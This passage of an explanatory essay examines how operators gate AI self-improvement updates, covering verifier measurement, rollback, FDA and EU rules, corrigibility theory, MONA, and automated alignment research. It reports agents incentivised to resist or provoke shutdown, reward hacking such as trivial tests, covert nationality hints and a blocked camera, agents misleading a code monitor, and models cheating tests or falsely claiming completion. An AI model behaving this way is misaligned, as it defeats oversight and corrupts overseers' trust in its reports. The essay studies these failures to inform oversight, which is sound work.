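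A good score on one condition cannot make up for a bad score on the other. Even an excellent judge sometimes approves a harmful change, and without a stored copy of the previous version, that mistake may be permanent. If the judge is worthless, an operator with a stored copy can undo every change, but customers still get one arbitrary version of the agent after another.

Wang and Qi apply the rule on the platform they built at the company Uniphore. The platform can deploy edits to instructions, tool descriptions and skills without a person's approval. Weight updates need approval, even though the platform keeps the old weights, because the verifier that checks them is a learned judge, and this kind of judge can fail without anyone noticing.

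### Measuring a verifier's strength

Verifier strength is the agreement between a verifier and a trusted reference when both score the same conversations. The reference can be a program or a fixed set of conversations that people have labelled. Wang and Qi had an AI judge score 80 conversations from the simulated airline and compared its verdicts with the benchmark's check. The counts below follow from the errors they report.

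| | Reference: pass | Reference: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 30 | 4 |
| Judge: fail | 8 | 38 |

They measure agreement with the Matthews correlation. It multiplies the two counts where the verdicts agree, subtracts the product of the two counts where they differ, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

$$\sigma = \frac{30 \times 38 - 4 \times 8}{\sqrt{34 \times 46 \times 38 \times 42}} \approx 0.70.$$

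A strength of 1 means perfect agreement, and a verifier that always gives the same verdict has a strength of 0. Such a verifier can still be highly accurate. If 95 of an airline's 100 test conversations are good, a verifier that approves everything is 95 percent accurate.

The figure of 0.70 is much less certain than 80 conversations would suggest, because they came from only 20 tasks, each run four times. All four wrong approvals came from one task, and the eight wrong rejections came from two. Allowing for this clustering, the 95 percent interval for the judge's strength runs from 0.36 to 1.00. To show that a judge wrongly approves at most 5 percent of failures, an operator would need to test it on about 59 different failing tasks and find no wrong approvals.

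Two verifiers of equal strength can also make opposite mistakes. A program that compared the agent's actions with a list of correct ones scored 0.67, close to the judge. It wrongly approved 21 percent of the failed conversations it evaluated, compared with the judge's 10 percent, but the sample is too small to establish that the two differ. Since only wrong approvals let a harmful change through, Wang and Qi suggest that operators set a separate limit on them where they could do serious harm.

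The choice of reference is a more basic problem. In 76 of the 80 conversations, the reference checked only the final database, which doesn't show whether the agent asked first. A judge could agree with the reference perfectly and still miss the fault that "confirm before any cancellation" is meant to fix, and a judge that correctly objected to the missing question would score lower. Before the airline lets this instruction take effect without a person's approval, its staff would need to label conversations by whether the agent obtained consent and measure the judge against those labels.

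### Do weaker verifiers choose worse changes?

The rule assumes they do, and Wang and Qi tested this with eight versions of the airline agent. They created verifiers of known strength by flipping a random share of the reference's verdicts. Each verifier then picked the version it scored highest. At a strength of about 0.6, the chosen version solved 0.3 percentage points fewer test tasks than a perfect verifier's choice. The loss grew to 1.6 points at a strength of 0.4 and 6.7 points at zero.

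The trend is in the expected direction but is not statistically significant, and the same test on the simulated online shop found no trend. The eight versions were too alike for the choice among them to matter much, since even a random pick lost only about 7 points on average. Wang and Qi estimate that they would have needed about 220 test tasks instead of 20.

The assumption seems safe, since a verifier that carries no information would be unlikely to choose as well as a perfect one. But the experiment doesn't establish how strong a verifier needs to be. The strength at which losses began to rise was 0.41, 0.56 or 0.49, depending on how many runs the gate averaged, so each operator has to find its own minimum strength.

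Even with a perfect verifier, an operator can be too optimistic about the version it picks. The version picked this way scored 20 points higher on the tasks used to choose it than on the reserved tasks. Some of that gap may be luck, because the highest-scoring version often just happened to have good runs. Wang and Qi recommend judging each candidate by the lower end of its confidence interval and keeping some tasks out of the selection, though they have not yet compared these methods on their own data.

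### A gate that ignored half its instructions

An automatic gate can stop working without producing an error. Before Uniphore's platform trains a model, an AI judge scores the diversity of the training examples from 0 to 1, and the platform discards sets that score too low. Under its instructions, the judge should score a set higher if it draws on many different tasks and lower if a few tasks supply most of the examples. The engineers had assumed the gate worked because it always returned a score.

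Wang and Qi gave the gate sets of examples that differed only in how much one task dominated. In the configuration the platform used, the gate returned a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied a third of the examples or five sixths. The score was still 0.250 after they deleted every mention of dominance from the gate's input. Across the whole study, the score stayed constant in 9 of 37 configurations. A gate with a constant score passes either every unbalanced set or none, depending on the threshold.

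All nine failures involved the smallest of three judge models. That model also ran 33 of the 37 configurations, so the count alone is weak evidence, but on identical inputs both larger models responded to dominance. The small model failed erratically. For one agent, it ignored dominance when the examples came from three tasks but responded to it when they came from six. For another, it responded with three tasks but not with four, five or eight. An engineer who tested only one case could easily have concluded that the gate was sound.

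An operator can test for this failure by removing the property that the gate is supposed to measure and checking whether the score changes. Wang and Qi needed only 40 calls to the judge to do this. They also recommend checking that technical settings take effect. Their company's own gateway had been dropping the required answer format from requests without reporting an error. Replacing the vague instruction with a number fixed the gate. When the prompt capped the score at 0.10 for any set in which one task supplied more than half the examples, the judge complied in 30 of 30 runs, compared with 0 of 30 under the original wording.

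These results come from a gate for training data, so they do not show how often judges of whole agents fail in this way. But they show that a measurement of strength applies only to the configuration tested. If the airline moves its judge to a new model or rewrites the judge's prompt, the old measurement no longer applies, and updates should go to a person until someone measures the judge again.

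### What a stored copy brings back

Wang and Qi use two measures of how well an operator can recover from a bad change. *Restoration fidelity* is the share of test tasks with the same outcome after the change is undone as before it was made. *Blast radius* is the share of tasks whose outcome differed while the change was live. Both need a baseline, because outcomes vary between runs of the same agent. On the 20 test tasks, two sets of runs of the unchanged airline agent agreed 95 percent of the time.

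Restoring the stored instructions matched that baseline exactly, as one would expect of identical text.

The more informative test imitated an operator who had no copy of the old instructions. The researchers hid those instructions and asked the software to write an undo. Its three attempts restored the original outcome on 75, 83 and 90 percent of tasks, against a baseline of 98 percent for that set. The gate rejected all three, so in practice the airline would have been stuck with a bad change that the same gate had let in. The three attempts were close variants of one another, so they are weak evidence about other ways of writing an undo.

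The three approved edits were small but had large blast radii, changing 24, 28 and 24 percent of outcomes. Wang and Qi subtracted the 8 percent of outcomes that differ even without an edit, which leaves an average of 17 percent (95 percent interval 8 to 27).

Wang and Qi tested their own platform and formulated the rule after building it. The only updates they tested from start to finish were edits to instructions, and they did this in a simulation. They based the decision to send weight updates to a person on their definitions, not on an experiment. They leave out agents that try to deceive the verifier, so the rule addresses only honest mistakes.

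### The airline's updates, and a refund already paid

The table applies the rule to five updates that the airline's loop might propose.

| Proposed update | Is the old version stored? | Is the judge's strength known and sufficient? | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Confirm before any cancellation" | Yes | Yes, against staff labels for consent | May go live unattended |
| The same line, a week after the judge moved to a new model | Yes | No | A person decides |
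| Retrained weights, with the old weights kept | Yes | No | A person decides |
| Retrained weights that overwrite the old ones | No | Yes | A person decides |
| Refunds for delays of two hours instead of three | Yes | Yes | May go live unattended |

The last row leaves a gap, because reversing an update may not reverse what the agent did under it. Suppose the refund instruction goes live on a Friday evening, and by Monday the agent has paid $150 each to 400 passengers whose flights were between two and three hours late. Restoring the old instruction takes seconds and fully corrects the agent's behavior, but the airline can recover the $60,000 only by asking the passengers to return it.

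The rule permits this because $g$ describes only whether the airline can restore the *agent*. The rule does not use blast radius, which is a share of test tasks that pass or fail and so would not distinguish an unwanted refund from a clumsy answer. Wang and Qi acknowledge that blast radius is a lower limit on the harm, and that an operator must track effects such as refunds at the tool that carries them out.

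The airline could hold each refund for a day before paying it, so that it can still be cancelled. It could also cap total refunds during the first week of a new version. The simplest precaution is to require a person's approval for any update that can change what the agent pays, cancels or deletes, whatever the type of update. The type is a poor guide to the possible damage, because a single line of text can lead the agent to ask customers an extra question or to give away a month's profit.

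The rule would also require a person to approve some commercial updates. Meituan stores earlier versions of CARE-31B, but it has not reported how often its AI inspector agrees with human reviewers, so the model's weight updates would need the human approval they already get. Cursor updates Composer every few hours, and those updates would also need a person's approval unless Cursor has measured its tests and rewards against a trusted reference.

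### Approving a range of changes in advance

Regulators of medical software can approve some updates in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes a limited range of future changes and the tests that each must pass. The regulator reviews this plan once, together with the product. Later updates that stay within the plan need no new application.

In the United States such a document is called a *predetermined change control plan*. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration explicit authority over these plans in 2022, according to RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance*. The agency finished its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance covers all three main routes to market for a device.

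FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. In the *description of modifications*, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, which should be few, specific and testable, and states whether software will make them automatically or a person will take part. The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and release it. In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks. The agency's summary of the current version (2025) describes the same three parts.

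The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but treats them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set explicit boundaries for them. It also recommends that manufacturers state on the label that the device has an update plan and that updates may change how it performs.

Under a plan, the regulator approves a range of changes and doesn't review each update within it, but the manufacturer must still review and approve each one. In its November letter clearing a plan for a lung-scan program, the FDA (2025) reminded the company that quality rules still require manufacturers to review, approve and document design changes.

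### One device and its first planned update

The program in that letter is Fibresolve, made by Imvaria. It analyses chest CT scans and reports whether they suggest idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Specialists use its answer alongside other evidence. The plan permits a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as the patient's age, as long as the program still uses the scan. Each new version must perform at least about as well as the previous one on statistical tests chosen beforehand.

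*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports an update made under the plan. Version 2 adds a second model that uses age, sex and lung capacity, and combines its result with version 1's. The program still uses version 1 alone for patients whose lung capacity hasn't been measured, so the old version remains in daily use as well as in storage.

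The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 detected 37 of the 83, compared with 34 for version 1, and correctly cleared 88.0 percent of the others, up from 86.6 percent. Neither gain is statistically significant, but the plan required only evidence that neither measure had fallen by more than 10 percentage points, and version 2 met that requirement easily.

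Ten points is a generous margin for a program that detects about 40 percent of cases. A rough calculation from the published interval suggests that a version could have passed with a detection rate five points lower. If each new version had to match only the one before it, performance could decline over a series of passes, a problem known as bio-creep. The plan partly protects against this by requiring every version to meet the original targets of detecting more than 30 percent of cases and clearing more than 80 percent of other patients. Those minimums would prevent a collapse, but they are well below what version 1 achieved.

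The choice of patients raises a second concern. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, who include Imvaria's chief executive, tested version 2 on the 300 patients from version 1's original study. Reusing them allows a precise comparison and saves the cost of a new trial. But if Imvaria tests every new version on them, it will tend to select versions that suit those 300 people. They acknowledge that their test is not an independent validation. They also date the plan to the device's first authorisation in 2024, whereas the FDA letter describes it as an addition to the original device.

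Few manufacturers have such plans so far. Of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7 percent) had one, 15 of them in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The agency also wants to extend the approach beyond AI, and its priorities in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* include final guidance on change plans for medical devices in general.

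### Systems that keep learning under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act similarly imposes its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and medical devices. Before such a system reaches the market, it must undergo a *conformity assessment*, which checks it against requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. The airline's customer-service agent would probably not count as high-risk.

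A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by Daniel Schnurr, defines it as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128*, as published by the European Commission, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

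Article 43(4) of the Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A provider could therefore declare that a system will adapt to new data within stated limits. The system needs a new assessment if it goes beyond those limits in a way that affects compliance.

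The Act also addresses *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs become the inputs it later learns from. For example, a hiring system that learns only from the people it recommended gets no data on how well the rejected candidates would have done. Article 15, in the version adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, even if they declared the learning process in advance.

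None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. The earlier date applies to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The boundary between routine and substantial changes remains unclear. CERRE, a think tank whose work on these rules had input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, illustrates this with a retailer that buys a system to rank job applicants. If the retailer also starts using it to choose employees for promotion and to analyse video recordings, that is probably a substantial modification. Other cases are harder:

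- The retailer retrains the system every year on the latest applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- Staff lower the cut-off for the shortlist through a settings page that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one, and the accuracy changes considerably.

Whether any of these needs a new assessment depends largely on what the vendor wrote in the first one. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe the range of possible changes broadly, and an assessor who accepts a vague description approves changes that nobody has thought of yet. The EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines, and CERRE suggests that they list changes that may affect compliance, including revised system prompts and new arrangements for human oversight. Under such a list, a company that removed the person who approves updates might need a new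 assessment for that reason alone.

### One change at a time, or a whole range?

Approving a range of updates at once saves time. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that reviewing each update separately could delay useful improvements for patients. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* adds that one-off approval assumes the product will stay the same, which is a poor assumption for a system that learns from new data.

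A second advantage is that people set the standard before they see any candidate. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite testers' unease because the user data looked good. A limit set months earlier is harder to argue away when a launch is close and the candidate is popular.

Range approval could also give reviewers more time for the updates that need their attention. If the airline's reviewer has ten hours a week for forty proposals, she can give each one 15 minutes. If thirty are harmless rewordings that fit an approved range, she has an hour for each of the other ten. The experiments on human review suggest that she may not use the hour well, but with only 15 minutes she would have little chance to review an update carefully.

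The argument for reviewing each change is that a plan includes only the tests somebody thought of. GPT-4o's testers could say that something felt off before anyone had a way to measure it, and nobody can raise that kind of objection without seeing the candidate update. A missing test can also let through every update with the corresponding fault, whereas a reviewer who overlooks a harmful proposal lets through only that one.

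An update can also stay within its approved range and make other programs work worse. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second program uses the estimate to suggest how much anaesthetic to give, and a third uses it to determine when to alert the ward. The maker of the first program releases an update within the approved range that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the other two were designed around the old estimates, so the alerts may get worse even though nobody has changed the program that produces them. The maker has no test that would reveal the problem because the other programs belong to different companies. Someone at the hospital who reviewed the update might at least ask what else relies on the risk score.

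The better choice depends on how well people can describe a change before it exists. Fibresolve answers a single yes-or-no question, and doctors eventually learn the right answer for most patients. A customer-service agent can say almost anything, and its operator may need months to discover that a new behavior is harmful. Advance approval therefore suits Fibresolve better than the airline's agent as a whole, though it could still work for parts of the agent. For example, the airline might approve in advance any rewording that leaves the agent's payments and bookings unchanged on a fixed set of conversations, as long as the new version also performs no worse than either the current version or the original.

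### When an update leaves the range

Under the American guidance, if the plan does not mention a change, the ordinary rules apply and require a new application for anything that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If the plan does mention the change, but the new version fails a test or the company did not follow the agreed method, the company will likely need a new application before release. The FDA warns that departing from a plan would generally put the device in breach of the law, and that it may seize products or seek a court order. A company that wants to widen the range its plan allows must normally apply for that too.

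In the EU, a change beyond the declared range requires a new conformity assessment if it affects compliance or the system's purpose. But CERRE notes that the Commission's general guide to product rules lets manufacturers reuse tests for anything the change does not affect. If the retailer makes this substantial modification itself, it may become the system's legal provider and take on the vendor's duties.

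When a proposed update falls outside the range, the airline's software should keep the current version in service and send the proposal to a person. A system that learns continuously is harder to handle because it can cross a limit without anyone proposing an update. The operator has to test it on a schedule and be ready to restore a version that passes the current tests, or to pause the service if no version does.

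A person or program also has to decide whether each proposal fits the range, and a program that does this is another verifier whose strength needs measuring. The instruction "always offer delayed passengers the most generous option" does not contain the word "refund", so a filter that searches for payment terms would let it through. A trial run that lists every payment the candidate makes would catch it if the test conversations include a delayed flight. The loop must not be able to change the range or the filter, because otherwise it could widen the range and make updates without anyone's approval.

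## Does supervision still work when AI systems do most of the improving?

Suppose the airline's loop now finds the failures, works out their causes, retrains the model and writes the report for the reviewer. She can still refuse an update, but she no longer follows the reasoning behind most updates. Her review protects the airline only if her refusals take effect even when the system could bypass them. She also needs a way to recognise a bad update whose reasoning she can't fully follow.

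### Systems that accept correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must preserve people's ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents. An airline agent that accepted every rollback would still fail the last condition if it trained a successor that did not accept them.

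An agent that maximises some utility function $U$ will usually achieve more of $U$ if it keeps running and keeps its goal. It therefore has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, even after it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about self-modification has the same implication.

Paying the agent to shut down seems an obvious remedy. Soares and colleagues model an agent that acts once, sees whether people press a shutdown button, and acts again. Its utility is

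$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S & \text{if somebody does,} \end{cases}$$

where $U_N$ rewards normal work and $U_S$ pays an amount $c$ for shutting down. They prove that the agent may work to prevent the press if $c$ is too low, and to provoke it if $c$ is too high.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50 percent chance that staff will press the button. Behaving normally is then worth $5 + 0.5c$. The agent could conceal a fault, which would cut the chance to 10 percent but reduce the value of normal work to 9. Concealment is then worth $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1c$, which is better than behaving normally whenever $c$ is below 7.75. The agent could also do something alarming, which would raise the chance to 90 percent and again reduce the value of normal work to 9. This is worth $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9c$, which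 is better than behaving normally whenever $c$ is above 10.25.

A reward of 10 would remove both incentives here, but an operator could hardly work out the right figure for a real agent. The agent must also build only successors that obey the shutdown button, and otherwise do its normal work. None of the proposals Soares and colleagues examined was shown to meet all their requirements. They advise against simply adding penalties for deception, because an agent with a reason to mislead people would look for methods the penalties don't cover.

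The argument applies to agents that consistently maximise a fixed function, which the airline's agent does not do. Its engineers can also restore old files without its cooperation. The theory is more useful as a warning about what not to build as these loops become more capable.

### Approval instead of goals

Christiano (2017), in a post also titled *Corrigibility*, starts from a different kind of agent. For each action $a$ it considers, an *approval-directed* agent predicts how its overseer would answer "how happy would you be if I did $a$?", and it uses those predictions to choose. When someone presses the off button, the agent turns off because its overseer wants it to at that moment, so nobody has to balance rewards to make it accept shutdown. Christiano thinks the prediction is fairly easy, because an agent needs only a crude model of people to know that they want the off button to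 work and do not want to be lied to.

Christiano also claims that a roughly corrigible system will help to correct itself. For example, the airline's agent might have a slightly wrong idea of how generous the airline wants to be with refunds when it prepares training data for its successor. If it pursued its own idea, it would pass the error on. But a corrigible agent knows that the airline would prefer a successor with a more accurate idea, so it has a reason to send doubtful cases to staff. Christiano calls the set of systems that improve in this way a *basin of attraction*, and compares them to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam. If he is right, errors could shrink over a long series of AI-written updates instead of adding up.

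Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, thinks people should not rely on corrigibility unless they can formalise it and check it themselves, because a system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people and then apply the same principle in an extreme way once it is more capable. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons rather than be a rule it could reinterpret later. But he concedes that corrigibility learned from examples can fail in unfamiliar situations, and that some small changes would push a system out of the basin.

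*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract picture of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find problems, understand them and fix them. On that reading, engineers drive much of the improvement in the system's behaviour. They stop when they can no longer see problems, which may happen long before the system is fully corrigible. In the booking agent trained by Williams and colleagues, for example, filtering out the visible failures left one that was harder to detect.

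The experiments on drift also give the claim little support. Agents that collected notes from harmless tasks became more willing to carry out harmful requests, and nothing in the agents reversed the trend. Nobody had designed those agents to be corrigible, so the results do not refute Christiano, but they suggest that an operator can't assume today's agents start inside the basin.

### Training on foresight

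In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. Reinforcement learning normally gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. If the airline's agent helped to write the checklist for judging its own work, it could get more reward later by writing an easy checklist now. A reviewer who did not see how the steps were connected might find each one acceptable.

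MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step $i$, the two methods maximise

$$\text{ordinary training: } r_i + \sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i} r_j, \qquad \text{MONA: } r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i,$$

where $r$ is the reward at a step and $\gamma$ discounts later ones. MONA drops the later rewards, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a future payoff. To keep it from becoming short-sighted, the overseer adds $r^{A}$, a judgement made in advance of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task.

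In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The feedback on the tests assessed whether they were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward rose, while its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With a training method called MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. Both methods received the same feedback, and the researchers repeated each run ten times.

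In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. The MONA-trained model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

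In a third experiment, an agent in a simple grid was supposed to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and collected the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not.

The benefit disappeared when approval depended on results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the outcome as the approval score. The summariser learned to steer the frozen model, and nationality again influenced the loan decisions. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible before seeing its result.

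This finding complicates any plan to reward the model that writes update proposals according to how an update performs months later, because the model would then have a reason to arrange the later measurements in its favour. Basing the reward on the reviewer's advance judgement instead brings back the problem of persuasive summaries. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval, and that it does not prevent one-step hacks, such as flattering a user. They prefer to combine it with better oversight of single steps, which seems sensible if the steps are small enough for a reviewer to understand.

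MONA may also rule out good plans that people cannot understand. The Go program AlphaGo once played a brilliant move that experts at first took for a blunder, and an agent trained only on experts' approval would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for systems far more capable than people and do not recommend it for current ones. So far they have tested it only on two-step tasks and a toy grid. They also had to tell the programming model to write bad code at first so that training had something to improve.

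### Anthropic's automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents do nearly all the work of repairing other models. They chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and leaking private information. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again.

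For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the remaining gap that the repair closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

A model that rose from 60 to 80 percent had closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which drops to zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. The evaluation disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and one further benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

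The agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's own summary. The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always appeared in Petri, a tool that tests models in open-ended conversations. This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn the quirks of one test.

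The comparison with people is weaker. Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on a method for one of seven failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. But the researchers could not run their ideas before submitting them, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, a problem that a single trial run might have revealed. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' results.

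According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 percent of the deception gap and people closed 20 percent, which is the average of six human proposals. The agents' advantage over the best of those proposals was 20 percent, according to the same summary. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison, and present it as a case for letting agents search and people refine what the agents find. The difference in cost supports their case, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher about $150.

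The team also started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and 30 from the agents' own, and the two groups did about equally well. Human guidance on where to start seems to have added little for failures that benchmarks already measure.

AI systems also did most of the checking:

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the failures and setting the rules | The researchers |
| Proposing methods and writing the code | Claude Opus 4.8 |
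| Approving the code before training | A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Comparing each written description with its code | Another AI monitor |
| Scoring the trained model | A separate evaluator, with AI judges for some benchmarks |
| Looking for cheating afterwards | An AI monitor, with Claude Opus 4.8 confirming each case |

The monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky score. In others, an agent imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported method. However, the 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and the same model served as both researcher and monitor. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of it, because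 Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that later models may not.

The team then let a weaker model train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. With about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Petri was both the target of the search and the measure of success, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations than the hidden benchmark results were. Anthropic calls the procedure roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal one, but normal training has to cover much more than ten failures.

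### Where the tests run out

The airline could use this approach for unconfirmed cancellations. Its staff would define consent, label conversations and hide some of them from the loop, which could then try hundreds of repairs that nobody reads. People would still control the outcome through the tests, but only if they knew what to test for.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute imagine a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. The assessment has to estimate how likely the new agent is to be *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers cannot safely measure this by giving the agent a chance to do serious harm, so they must run other tests, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results reveal about behaviour when the stakes are real. People make systematic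 mistakes in such judgements, and agents trained on people's approval will learn to make them too.

The argument does not require any agent to deceive on purpose. Training agents to win reviewers' approval favours errors that the reviewers miss, much as repeated repair can favour hidden failures. AI systems also make mistakes that people do not expect. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

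Errors can also arise when the evidence is combined. Suppose a dangerous system has a 10 percent chance of passing each of three tests. If the tests are independent, it has a 0.1 percent chance of passing all three. If all three rest on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 10 percent. An assessment that wrongly treated the tests as independent could therefore understate the risk by up to a factor of a hundred, even if every report were accurate. Shared mistakes are more likely when agents have the same weights and training data, and they are harder to find when there is more research to check.

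Science has survived many errors of judgement because later experiments exposed them. Most of the airline's mistakes also come to light, since an unwanted refund eventually appears in the accounts. Bowkis and colleagues worry about systems whose first serious mistake could be catastrophic. They argue that human approval becomes unreliable for such systems. They have not measured this, but current models already show some of the behaviour that could contribute to it. On impossible programming tasks, they report, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. Many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch.

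Chen and colleagues accept this limit and chose their task partly because benchmarks could replace open-ended human judgement. Human control therefore seems possible for faults that people can define and measure in advance, even if they understand few of the repairs. For other faults, reviewers depend increasingly on the system's own account of what it did.

### How much do AI systems already do?

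The laboratories' figures suggest that AI systems do much of the routine work but make fewer of the decisions. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the company's merged code in May 2026. Chen, Wang and Qu repeat the figure in their survey but decline to use the essay as evidence, and they note that choosing research directions remains a bottleneck. The share of code is also a poor measure of control, because a person may specify a program that Claude writes in full.

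In September, Anthropic published a broader estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claims to have an "automated research intern" that can complete well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. According to Help Net Security, more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The companies measure different things, so their numbers aren't comparable, but the rise within Anthropic is steep even if the ratings are generous.

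### What should people still do?

One answer is to have agents search for repairs while people decide what counts as a failure, build the tests and control deployment. The argument for this is that if AI systems accelerate the development of new capabilities while people repair faults by hand, the repairs will fall behind. Chen and colleagues have shown that the search can work at low cost, but not that a person controlling deployment would recognise a failure that the tests had missed.

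Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, want people involved much earlier. They propose training AI systems specifically to do research with people, from choosing the problem and designing the experiment to analysing the errors. They also propose building benchmarks for that skill. A reviewer who had helped design the airline's repair would know which alternatives had failed and why, so she would not have to rely on a summary at the end. People would also learn from the work and become better supervisors.

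Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, argue that having people and AI systems do the research together would be faster as well as safer, because past advances took many wrong turns and the two have complementary strengths. They offer no experiment to support this. Anthropic's finding that human ideas did not improve the search counts against the claim about speed, at least for problems with good benchmarks. The claim about safety is more persuasive, but it holds only as long as people contribute enough to keep understanding the work. Weston and Foerster expect AI systems to take on more of the work over time, and a company under pressure could easily reduce the human part to a formality.

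The agenda "Supervising AIs Improving AIs", which Pope developed with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, focuses on what changes between one model and the next. They suspect that AI-written training data is riskier than AI-designed architectures, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data. Suppose a model with a slight bias against some group removes texts it judges implausible from its successor's training data. It may remove too many favourable texts about that group, and the successor may then be more biased when it filters the next set. If each round removed 5 percent of the remaining favourable texts, about 60 percent would be left after ten rounds.

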